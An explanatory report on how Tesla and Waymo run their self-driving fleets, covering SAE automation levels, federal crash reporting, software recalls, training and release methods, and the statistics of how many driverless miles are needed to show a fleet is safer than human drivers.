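# Self-driving fleets and the evidence for their safety: Tesla and Waymo

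## Driver assistance and driverless cars: who is responsible for the driving

In everyday speech, a self-driving car is one whose software steers, accelerates and brakes. The phrase covers two arrangements, which differ most when something goes wrong. In some cars a person sits behind the wheel, watches the road and corrects the software, while in others nobody on board has that job. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in several American cities in cars with no driver. Tesla sells its customers software that they have to supervise, and since January 2026 it has also run taxis with no supervisor on board. Both companies say that their technology is safer than human drivers. The evidence needed to support that claim depends on who is doing the driving. This is hard for an onlooker to tell, because a supervised car and a driverless one can behave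 identically for hours.

### The driving task and the levels of automation

Engineers and regulators take most of their vocabulary from *J3016* (2021), a standard written by SAE International, an association of automotive engineers. The driving task is everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, controlling speed, watching and responding to the surroundings, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination. The operating domain is the set of places, roads, speeds, weather and hours in which engineers designed the system to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The fallback is the response when a system can no longer do its share of the driving because a component has failed or the car is about to leave its operating domain. Either a person takes over the driving, or a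 person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, called the "minimal risk condition".

The levels of driving automation depend on how the human and the software divide the driving. At Level 0 the human does all of it. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, while the human keeps watching the road and remains the driver. At Level 3 the software does all the driving within its operating domain, but a person must be ready to take over when alerted. A Level 4 system also handles the situations in which a Level 3 system would need a person to take over. A Level 5 system would do the same without limits on where and when it can drive. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars do not exist, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) of its research.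 This report mostly concerns Levels 2 and 4.

Suppose a car is travelling at 40 mph behind a slow lorry, and its software decides to move left without having detected a motorcycle in that lane. BSI's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2023), a definition from the British standards body, separates choices that take seconds, such as picking a lane and judging a gap, from steering and braking corrections that take milliseconds. In this example, the software does both.

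The driver of a Level 2 car is responsible for noticing hazards that the system misses, even if the driver is reading a phone. If the system doesn't detect a motorcycle, for example, it can't give a warning, so the driver must check the mirror, see the motorcycle, and hold the wheel or brake. Under SAE International's definition, a Level 2 system can detect and respond to only some events, and the driver must handle the rest.

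If the software in a Level 4 car makes the same mistake, nobody inside has a duty to look, because everyone is a passenger, even in the front seat. The system has to detect its own error, perhaps because another sensor picks up the motorcycle a moment later, and abandon the manoeuvre in time. If it doesn't, the motorcyclist has the last chance to avoid a crash. If a camera fails halfway through the lane change, a Level 2 driver finishes it by hand, while a Level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe stop with whatever equipment still works.

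The levels do not measure quality. SAE International explains that no test can establish a system's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the system to do and what it told the user to do. A Level 2 system is still Level 2 after a thousand miles without a correction. Testing a Level 4 system with an employee ready to grab the wheel does not change its level either. The level applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can offer several levels. The roles that the levels define are technical, and the law determines who pays after a crash.

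### Waymo and Tesla

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It runs a Level 4 taxi fleet. The company maintains the cars, controls their software and decides which streets they use, and riders do none of the driving. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles with no human driver through June 2026, which it calls "rider-only" miles. Its cars also drive with employees at the wheel, so crash counts need to separate the two kinds of driving. Of 89 Waymo crashes between 2021 and 2024 that researchers at IIHS judged serious enough for a police report, 25 happened under human supervision.

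Tesla first put Level 2 software into cars that private people own and drive wherever they like, and only later started a taxi service. That service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor, an employee who watches the software and can intervene, in each car. Tesla removed the monitors gradually. The first rides without them took place in January 2026, and in August Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the whole Austin fleet now appeared to be running without them. Tesla's own count of driverless miles was just over one million at the start of September, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026).

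Three Tesla names are often confused. Autopilot is the older driver-assistance system, which mainly keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. FSD (Supervised), short for "Full Self-Driving", also follows a route through city streets, stops at traffic lights, turns at junctions and changes lanes. Both are Level 2 systems, despite the second one's name, and a customer who uses either is the driver throughout. Robotaxi is the ride service, in which Tesla puts the car on the road and the customer is a passenger. Miles that customers cover with FSD (Supervised) are therefore not driverless miles, even if the driver rarely had to step in. An Autopilot crash from years ago is also weak evidence about a Robotaxi today.

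The Cybercab, which Tesla builds for its taxi service, has no steering wheel. Dow (2026), in *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, reported in October that Tesla might deliver some to private customers by the end of the year, but that the buyers would not be able to use them. A Level 2 system needs a driver who can steer, which is impossible in a Cybercab.

### Police reports, injuries and miles

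Most data on human crash rates comes from police reports. An officer records the vehicles, the place and the circumstances, and grades each person's injury on a five-letter scale: K for killed, A for a suspected serious injury, such as a broken leg (older forms say "incapacitating"), B for a suspected minor injury, such as a visible bruise, C for a possible injury, such as a sore neck with no visible sign of harm, and O for no apparent injury. The officer is not a doctor, so the middle grades are rough. Researchers often group K and A as "serious injury or worse".

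Many crashes are never reported to the police. Drivers generally have to report a crash that injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage (the amount varies by state), but many don't, to protect their insurance premiums. IIHS estimates that around half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo, citing research by the federal vehicle-safety regulator NHTSA, uses 32 percent for injury crashes. For crashes with only property damage, Waymo's page gives 60 percent in one place and 69.7 percent in another, which suggests that these estimates are rough.

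To turn crashes into a rate, researchers divide by vehicle miles travelled, the total distance that all the vehicles in an area cover. The result depends on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. Suppose drivers in a city cover 100 million miles in a year and have 150 two-car crashes and 50 single-car crashes. That is 200 crashes, or 2 per million miles, but 350 crashed vehicles, or 3.5 per million miles. A taxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars, so a fleet that drove exactly like the average human would have a rate of 3.5, and comparing it with 2 would make it look much worse than it is. The careful studies therefore use the crashed-vehicle rate.

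### The federal crash-reporting order

Police forms were not designed to record whether software was driving, so since 2021 NHTSA has required named companies, currently 106, to report crashes involving automation directly to the agency. The current version of the requirement, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers crashes on public roads in which a Level 2 system or an automated driving system (Level 3 and above) was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The order includes those 30 seconds because people take over at the last moment. Otherwise, if a driver grabbed the wheel two seconds before impact, the crash would be classified as one that happened under human driving.

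| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | Automated driving system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or similar road user struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, none of the above | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000, none of the above | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
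| Less damage, but the automated car was the only vehicle or hit something | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

NHTSA requires companies to report more crashes for automated driving systems because the software does the whole driving task. A rear-end collision that does $5,000 of damage, with no airbag deployment, tow or hospital visit, appears in the data if a driverless taxi runs into the other car but not if a Level 2 car does. Raw crash counts for the two categories therefore can't be compared. A safety monitor does not change a car's category, because the definition of automated driving systems includes prototypes with a safety operator if the maker intends them to become such systems.

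The 2025 amendment loosened the reporting thresholds. Before it, companies had to report the worst crashes within a day, automated driving systems had no minimum for property damage, and a tow-away was enough to make a Level 2 crash reportable. The new $1,000 minimum mostly excludes minor bumps in which someone else hit the automated car. IIHS gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while entering a parking lot, which counted as a crash under the old rules. It would apparently still count under the wording of the new ones because no other vehicle was involved. Even so, crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

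Federal reports and police reports cover different sets of crashes. IIHS researchers reviewed the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates, cases with no real crash, and cases with the automation off, which left 736 crashes on public roads. They judged that an ordinary driver would probably have reported 22 percent of these to the police. The two kinds of report also grade injuries differently. Companies use words such as "minor", "moderate" and "serious" on the federal form, while police use letter codes. To count serious injuries as the police do, Waymo requests the police report for each crash it filed as serious or fatal, and includes those the officer coded K (fatal) or A (suspected serious injury).

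The largest gap in the federal data is mileage. Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive, so the data provide crash counts but not crash rates. In its crash study, IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, the one company that had volunteered its driverless mileage. NHTSA declined to add a mileage requirement in May 2026. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it explained that the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare technologies, and that investigators can ask for mileage when they need it. This is reasonable for defect investigators, but everyone else must rely on what the companies choose to publish.

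Two more weaknesses affect Level 2 data most. A company has to report only the crashes it hears about, so a high count can simply reflect good telemetry. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to the data, warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit data after a crash may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. Companies may also ask the agency to withhold the entries outside analysts would most like to read: the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operating domain.

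### What a recall means when the fix is software

Under American law, a manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must conduct a recall, which means notifying NHTSA and the owners and fixing the defect free of charge. NHTSA treats driving software as "motor vehicle equipment", so this duty covers flaws in code as well as faulty hardware. The fix may be an update that the car downloads overnight, without a trip to a garage. A company-run fleet may have no outside owners to notify, and the operator can install the fix on every car before the public hears of the recall.

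The size of a recall mostly reflects how widely the company had installed the affected software version. Every car with that version has the same flaw, so a recall of thousands of vehicles may follow from a handful of incidents. Companies change their software all the time, but they are legally required to issue a recall only when a change corrects a safety defect. The recall filing establishes that the company has acknowledged a defect and offered a remedy, but evidence that the remedy works has to come from later driving.

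### Two different things to prove

With a supervised system, a crash caused by the software usually takes two failures: the software makes a dangerous error, and the driver doesn't catch it. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software makes one such error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 out of 100. The result is one crash per million miles. If the software improves to one error every 100,000 miles, but the driver pays less attention because there is so little to do and catches only 9 out of 10, the result is still one crash per million miles. Without a driver, however, the first system would crash every 10,000 miles and the second every 100,000. Evidence about the safety of a Level 2 system therefore applies to the driver and the software together, not to the software alone.

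A driverless car has no human driver, so its crash record is direct evidence about the software and the company that runs it. According to SAE International, running a driverless fleet involves checking that each car is fit to go out, dispatching it, arranging remote help, repairing it, and dealing with the police and emergency crews. A private driver does much of this without thinking, by wiping a dirty windscreen or staying home in a flood. In a driverless fleet, someone has to decide in advance which streets are off limits when it rains and check that the sensors are clean. The case for removing the driver has to include evidence that this work is being done.

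## How the two companies train, release and expand their driving software

Waymo and Tesla both train neural networks to drive. A neural network is a program with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a computer changes during training until the program's outputs fit a large set of examples. Engineers choose the examples, the structure of the network and the score that training should improve, but they don't write a rule for each situation on the road. Nobody can tell how such software will drive just by reading it, so the companies have to find out from tests and driving records.

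### From sensor data to a steering command

The traditional design splits driving into three steps. Perception turns the sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as a motorcycle in the left lane, 12 metres behind and travelling at 45 mph. Prediction estimates where the motorcycle will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory, which is a path and a speed along it. Simpler control software then works out the steering and braking needed to follow the trajectory. The software repeats these steps many times a second. Tesla's sends a new command 36 times a second, according to the company's head of AI (Elluswamy, 2026, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*). At 40 mph the car travels about half a metre between commands.

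In a modular system each step is a separate program, which engineers can test on its own. If the car moves into the motorcycle's path, they can tell from the logs whether perception missed it, prediction misjudged its speed or planning failed to account for it. But each module passes on only the information its designers thought to include. Elluswamy describes one Tesla that waited for a line of chickens to cross the road and another that backed up and drove around some geese that were standing still. A perception module that reports only "bird, 8 metres ahead" leaves out the posture and leg movements that distinguish the two cases.

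An end-to-end network turns sensor data into driving commands, and training adjusts the whole network together. If the car brakes too late, training can change how the network processes the pixels as well as how hard it brakes, and engineers don't have to define what data one module passes to the next. But the numbers inside the network have no labels, so mistakes are harder to trace. In practice, modular and end-to-end designs overlap: both companies train large parts of their systems together and have the software produce some intermediate results that engineers can read.

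### Waymo's sensors, maps and foundation model

Waymo's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras capture signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, which gives the precise shape of the surroundings. Radar uses radio waves to track speed, and it works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that safe driverless operation at scale needs all three, partly because one can compensate for another.

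Waymo's cars also carry detailed street maps, so the computer can spend more of its effort on whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Because a map can be out of date, Waymo treats it as one more input alongside the sensors and updates it continually.

Waymo once used many specialised models, such as one for pedestrians and one for traffic lights, but they became hard to maintain. It now uses fewer, larger models built around what it calls the Waymo Foundation Model. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its parts. A "sensor fusion encoder" combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into a list of objects and a richer numerical summary. A vision-language model, trained with Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lane beside it is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around. It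 is too slow to control the car, so it only supplies hints. A "world decoder" uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

The full model is also too big to run in a car. Waymo therefore trains large "teacher" models, then trains smaller "student" models, which run in the car, to reproduce what the teachers do. This technique is known as distillation.

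Before the car follows a trajectory, a separate validation layer checks it against physical limits and traffic laws and can reject it. Waymo calls this layer independent, but the foundation model also produces signals for validating trajectories, so the two may make some of the same mistakes. If the encoder misses a motorcycle, a check that relies on the same list of objects would not flag a lane change into its path. Waymo gives no figures in either post for how often the layer rejects a trajectory or lets a bad one through.

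### Tesla's cameras and end-to-end network

Tesla's cars drive mainly by camera, without lidar or radar, and use navigation maps rather than detailed ones like Waymo's. A single network takes in video from eight cameras, sound, the route and measurements of the car's motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration command.

Elluswamy illustrated the difficulty with a calculation in an October 2025 post, which wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduced in translation. The calculation assumes seven cameras that each record 36 frames a second at five million pixels, and a network that needs the last 30 seconds of input to drive well. Dividing each frame into patches of five by five pixels gives about 1.5 billion patches. Other inputs bring Elluswamy's total to roughly two billion, which the network has to reduce to two numbers.

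With so many inputs, the network can learn patterns that fit the training data but have nothing to do with why the driver acted. In a June 2026 version of the talk, Elluswamy gave the example of tree branches shaking when a car brakes. A network that learned to brake for shaking branches would do well on that recording but brake needlessly on other windy days. Tesla's remedy is more varied data, in which branches often shake without the driver braking.

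Elluswamy also argues that driving is full of small value judgements that are hard to write down. A car approaching a large puddle can drive through it or cross into the oncoming lane, and the better choice depends on the size of the puddle, the traffic and how far ahead the car can see. A network can learn this trade-off from drivers who have faced it, but it will also learn their bad habits unless Tesla filters them out.

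Tesla also trains the network to produce outputs that help engineers find the causes of mistakes, including the positions of vehicles, the state of traffic lights, a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene and explanations in words. If a car parks too close to another, for example, engineers can check whether it misjudged the other car's shape. Much of this information is available only during training or debugging, because the car doesn't have time to generate it all while driving. Each car has two computers with separate power supplies, and each runs a copy of the network. This protects against a broken chip, but much less against a mistake the network has learned.

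### Learning from human drivers and from simulation

The simplest way to train a driving network is imitation learning, in which engineers adjust the network until its output matches what human drivers did in recordings. But good drivers rarely get into bad positions. If the network steers slightly too far right, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the cars in most of the recordings. The network has fewer examples of driving there, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the positions in the recordings.

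In a simplified example, the network makes ten decisions a second and gets one in 10,000 wrong. In a one-minute drive of 600 decisions, it makes 0.06 errors on average if it recovers from each one immediately. If instead the first error puts the car in a situation so unfamiliar that every later decision is wrong, the average is about 18, or 300 times as many. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the smaller figure but roughly quadruples the larger one. Real networks fall somewhere in between, depending on how many examples of recovery were in their training data.

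Reinforcement learning deals with this by having the network drive in a simulator, where it receives rewards for good outcomes and penalties for bad ones, and gradually shifts towards actions that score well. Its own mistakes put it in difficult positions, so it gets practice at getting out of them. The simulator has to respond to what the car does, because in a replayed recording the other cars would carry on as before even if the software swerved towards them.

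Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, tested both methods on a move from Boston to Singapore, where traffic drives on the left. Their network first learned by imitating Boston drivers. In simulated Singapore traffic, it reached its goal only 42 percent of the time. The researchers then had many copies of the network drive among each other on a map of Singapore. Each copy earned one point for reaching its goal and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. Another penalty discouraged the network from straying far from its original, human-like behaviour. Success rose to over 90 percent with no recordings of Singapore drivers in the training data. The scenes lasted only nine seconds. The software also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so the experiment is evidence about planning but not perception.

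Both companies combine the two methods. Waymo rewards and penalises its software in simulation, where a third model, the Critic, evaluates the driving. Tesla has trained a network to generate what all eight cameras would record after each steering or pedal command, and Elluswamy confirmed that the company penalises collisions in this simulation.

### The data loop and over-the-air updates

Tesla's fleet could record the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Elluswamy, but most driving is uneventful and of little use for training a network. Tesla therefore chooses the kinds of scene it wants, such as a school bus or a fire engine crossing a junction, and collects those. By June 2026 its self-driving software was in 1.3 million customer cars. Whenever their drivers take over, they also give Tesla a signal that something was wrong.

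Engineers then retrain the software and run regression tests, which check the new version on cases that earlier versions got right or wrong. Elluswamy described a case in which the software drove too close to someone walking a dog at night and the driver intervened. Tesla recreated the scene and ran a newer version in it, and the car left more room. Engineers need the whole collection of old cases because retraining a network to fix one behaviour can spoil another.

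Waymo's training loop starts with its driverless trips. The Critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates a better alternative for the same moment, and that alternative becomes training data. The company then tests the new version in simulation and releases it only after a safety review. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. The software therefore learns partly from its own driving, and a fault that the Critic can't recognise may persist through many rounds of training.

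The cars download the new version over the air. In a staged release, a company sends it to a few cars first, watches for problems and then sends it to the rest. This is a good way to catch common faults but a poor way to catch rare ones. Waymo's fleet drives about 3.9 million driverless miles a week. If one percent of the fleet received a version with a flaw that causes a crash every million miles, the first such crash would take about 26 weeks to appear on average. Once the whole fleet had that version, the flaw would cause about four crashes a week.

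A single software update can introduce a fault, such as misjudging motorcycles at dusk, into a whole fleet overnight, or remove one. Human drivers don't share faults in this way. An update also makes a company's past crash record weaker evidence about its current software. Waymo's older miles are still relevant if the new version drives much like the old one, but the company has to show that it does.

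### Waymo's route: one city at a time

Waymo enters a new city by mapping the streets and testing with trained employees, whom it calls specialists, at the wheel. It announced both steps for Munich in August 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). It then offers driverless rides to employees, next to selected members of the public, and finally to anyone with the app.

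The later steps can be quick. On 8 July 2026 Waymo said it would soon start driverless rides for employees in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By 2 September it was gradually admitting the public in all but Las Vegas, which brought the service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo took longer to open fully in Dallas and Houston, where it began carrying people from a waiting list in February and accepted everyone in August.

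Freeways are a separate stage because speeds are higher and a stopped car is more dangerous. When Waymo opened Dallas to everyone, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway trips in spring 2026 and resumed them gradually from the end of July. Waymo also goes back to an earlier stage when it introduces a new vehicle. It began testing its software in the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with specialists on board, even though the same generation of software was already moving into driverless service in new cities.

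Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 and was aiming for 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to an article by the news site Semafor cited in Stumpf (2026), *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. Bloomberg's estimates, cited in Herger (2026), *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, put more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix, but only dozens in Denver, so Waymo's national record mostly reflects driving in a few places.

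Waymo's weekly rides have grown from more than 400,000 in February (Fortune, 2026) to around half a million by August, according to DSHR's Blog (2026), a personal blog. Miles don't necessarily grow at the same rate as rides, because the taxis also drive without riders. Hubbard analyzed data from California's regulator and found that 47.9 percent of Waymo's miles there in the third quarter had no rider on board. An empty taxi can still hit someone, but it has no passenger to injure, so these miles affect comparisons between Waymo's injury rate and that of human drivers.

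### Tesla's route: from customer cars to the Cybercab

After years of supervised driving by customers, Tesla started its Austin service in June 2025 with about a dozen monitored cars, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Tesla counts miles without a monitor from 22 January 2026. In March, the unmonitored service still consisted of one car at a time in a small part of Austin, Electrek (2026) reported.

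Driverless rides in Dallas and Houston followed in April, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* that the company had counted 380,000 driverless miles by 22 July. The total passed one million at the start of September, so the cars must have averaged about 100,000 miles a week in between. By then Tesla was also running cars without monitors in Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had monitors, which James attributes to California's permit rules.

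The Cybercab joined the Austin service in September. By 2 December it was also carrying passengers in Dallas, and Tesla planned to start in Miami on 10 December, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. After removing the monitor from a Model Y, Tesla can easily put an employee back in to use the steering wheel, but the Cybercab has no steering wheel.

The 10 million miles in Kothari's headline come from a post by Tesla, which did not say whether they include supervised driving. If all of them were driverless, the fleet would have needed to average at least 840,000 miles a week from mid-October, about 50% more than in its best week until then. The fleet could have done that if it was growing fast, but Tesla's post is not evidence that it did.

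### Registered cars, cars in service and weekly miles

In November Tesla overtook Waymo in the number of automated vehicles registered in Texas. 凤凰网's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), a Chinese news report on the state's records, gives 1,321 for Waymo and 1,507 for Tesla, including 773 Cybercabs, 200 of them added in a single day. But a registered car may not be carrying passengers yet. Two weeks later Robotaxi Tracker, which combines public data with sightings, put Tesla's working fleet across all its cities at a little over 1,300 cars, fewer than the company had registered in Texas alone.

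| | Waymo | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars registered in Texas, 17 November 2026 | 1,321 | 1,507 |
| Estimated fleet, all cities | About 4,000 (October) | Over 1,300 (December) |
| Driverless miles per week, Austin | 406,000 (average, April to June) | 438,000 (week ending 18 October) |
| Driverless miles per week, all cities | 3.90 million (average, April to June) | 558,000 (best week to October) |

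Miles are a better measure of how much evidence a fleet is producing. Lambert (2026) gives the weekly figures in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, declared the contest over after Tesla passed Waymo's weekly mileage in Austin. But Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so the comparison was between Tesla's latest week and Waymo's spring average. Across all cities, Waymo was driving about seven times as far as Tesla, even on Waymo's older figures.

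### The dispute over the two routes

Tesla's Elluswamy argues that cameras capture enough information to drive, since people drive with their eyes, and that the remaining problem is for AI to extract it. Cameras are also cheap enough to put in every car the company sells. Tesla can then learn from its customers' driving, which gives it far more chances to record rare events. In June Elluswamy put the supervised system's total at more than 10 billion miles. An event that happens once every 100 million miles would have occurred about 100 times in that distance, but only two or three times in Waymo's 271 million driverless miles. Tesla also expects general methods with more data and computing power to beat hand-engineered ones, an idea known in AI research as the "bitter lesson".

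As evidence that the approach generalises, Elluswamy says that Tesla released its software in China without any Chinese training data, and shows videos of it driving on narrow mountain roads. The videos are selected successes, from cars with a driver ready to take over. Wang and colleagues found that software trained in Boston did badly in Singapore, but their Boston training set was only about eight hours of recorded traffic, so their finding is compatible with Elluswamy's account.

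Waymo disputes both the reliance on cameras alone and the use of purely end-to-end systems. Its head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and found that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates. Waymo also found that its models' perception was far better with cameras, lidar and radar than with any of the three removed. This is good evidence that lidar and radar help, but it doesn't establish that cameras alone are too weak to beat human drivers, since Waymo's system could be far enough above human level to stay there without the other sensors.

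In its August 2026 post, Waymo calls improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver a "false summit", arguing that supervision hides problems. If a car hesitates at a busy junction and the driver taps the accelerator, the trip continues, and Tesla never learns whether the car would have freed itself or blocked the road for ten minutes. Waymo says that only driving without a human exposes such cases. This is a serious objection to treating supervised miles as equivalent to driverless ones, but supervised miles can still be useful for training, and Waymo itself uses specialists in each new city. Axios points out that Waymo would benefit if regulators adopted a standard that rewards long driverless experience.

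Tesla's progress in 2026 counts against the strongest version of Waymo's argument, because Tesla started with driver assistance and now runs taxis without drivers. But it expanded gradually, much as Waymo does. It started with monitors, removed them from one car in one part of one city, and added cities over several months, rather than switching on driverless operation in its customers' cars. Waymo's narrower claim is that a company cannot move safely from driver assistance to driverless taxis, and only the crash record of Tesla's driverless cars can test that.

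## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

A driverless fleet has to drive many miles before its crash record can show that it is safer than human drivers. The number depends on how rare the type of crash is and how large the improvement is. A fleet may need billions of miles to show a modest reduction in deaths, but fewer than two million to show a large reduction in injury crashes.

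### The zero-event rule

Suppose a car has the same small chance r of a fatal crash in every mile, regardless of what happened in earlier miles. The chance of driving m miles without a fatal crash is then (1 − r)^m, which is almost exactly e^(−rm) when r is tiny. The average number of fatal crashes over that distance is rm, and the chance of exactly k fatal crashes is e^(−rm) × (rm)^k / k!, a formula known as the Poisson distribution.

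If a fleet would average three fatal crashes over some distance, the chance of having none is exp(−3), or about 5 percent. So if a fleet has driven m miles without a fatal crash, any true rate above 3/m would have made that record less than 5 percent likely. Statisticians then have "95 percent confidence" that the rate is below 3/m. To show with this confidence that its rate is below r, a fleet needs to drive 3/r miles without a fatal crash. The probability that the rate is below r also depends on how likely that seemed beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95 percent.

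The best-known use of this rule is Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, published in 2016 by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The requirement rises to about 435 million miles if one death occurs and about 580 million if two do.

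### Why small improvements take billions of miles

A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers will still have deaths, so it must drive enough miles for the difference to stand out from chance. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths at the 2013 rate, and a fleet that is 20 percent safer would average about 43. Chance typically moves a count of that size up or down by about its square root, or 6.6. The gap of 11 deaths is about 1.65 times as large, just enough for 95 percent confidence.

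About half the time, the fleet will have more deaths than its average rate predicts, and the test will miss the improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet must drive 11 billion miles for the test to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement, or 215 billion miles if the fleet is only 5 percent safer. The gap between the fleet's deaths and those expected from human drivers grows in proportion to distance, while chance variation grows only with the square root of distance, so halving the improvement roughly quadruples the miles needed.

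Large improvements are much easier to detect. A fleet with a death rate 80 percent lower than that of human drivers would average 1.3 deaths in 580 million miles. It would have an 87 percent chance of two or fewer deaths, which is few enough to show that its rate is lower than theirs. At its spring 2026 pace of 3.9 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027, or sooner if it keeps growing.

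More common events take even less driving to measure. The death rate in the table is the national rate from 2013. The other rates are the human benchmarks Waymo uses for ordinary streets in its cities, and they count vehicles involved in crashes.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no events | Expected in 2 million miles | Expected in 271.3 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
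| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 0.02 | 3 |
| Crash with serious injury or worse | 0.21 | 14 million | 0.4 | 58 |
| Crash with any airbag deployed | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3.2 | 437 |
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 7.5 | 1,020 |

### Waymo's serious-injury crashes

Waymo reports that its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.82 percent. This implies that Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers.

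With only three crashes, Waymo may have been lucky. An exact 95 percent Poisson interval puts its true average between 0.62 and 8.77 crashes. A fleet averaging 0.62 would have three or more crashes only 2.5 percent of the time, and one averaging 8.77 would have three or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time. Dividing both averages by 58, the number of crashes expected at the human rate, gives 1 to 15 percent of that rate. The smallest reduction the interval allows is about 85 percent.

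The interval accounts only for chance, not for other errors. If the human benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the expected number would be 29, and the minimum reduction would still be 70 percent. Waymo also leaves out cases for which it has not yet obtained a police report, and three more serious crashes would lower the minimum from 85 to 77 percent. Both errors together would lower it to about 55 percent. Waymo has therefore driven enough miles to judge this outcome, although the benchmark may still be unfair in other ways.

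### Fatal crashes and small fleets

The same 271.3 million miles are too few to draw conclusions about deaths. Human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance at the national rate. This estimate is rough because the national rate includes freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. Waymo says it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, and does not report fatal crashes separately.

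Between zero and three of Waymo's crashes with a serious injury or worse were fatal. If none were, the 95 percent interval would still include a fatality rate about 25 percent above the human one. (The upper limit here is 3.7 expected events rather than 3, because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5 percent at each end.) If three were, it would include a rate three times the human one. A company can reduce this uncertainty only with more miles or other kinds of evidence, not with better statistics.

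Two million driverless miles, a total that Tesla's fleet passed in the autumn of 2026, are too few to show that a fleet has fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Average human drivers would be expected to have 0.4 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet that drove as they do would have a 66 percent chance of having none. A record of no such crashes would be compatible with a rate almost nine times the human one.

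Crashes with any injury offer the best chance of an early result. With 7.5 expected, the fleet would need two or fewer to show an improvement. The expected number also depends on the city. Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Over two million miles, about 13 crashes would be expected in San Francisco but only about four in Phoenix, where the fleet would need to have no injury crashes at all to show an improvement.

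### When the software changes

These calculations all assume a constant crash rate, but Waymo's miles come from many software versions. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, treats each release as a sudden change in the risk that an insurer has to price. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) goes further and argues that data from earlier versions probably can't support a reliability claim about machine-learning software, because nobody can explain the software's behaviour well enough. If that is right, the mile count restarts with every update, and a single version might never reach 275 million.

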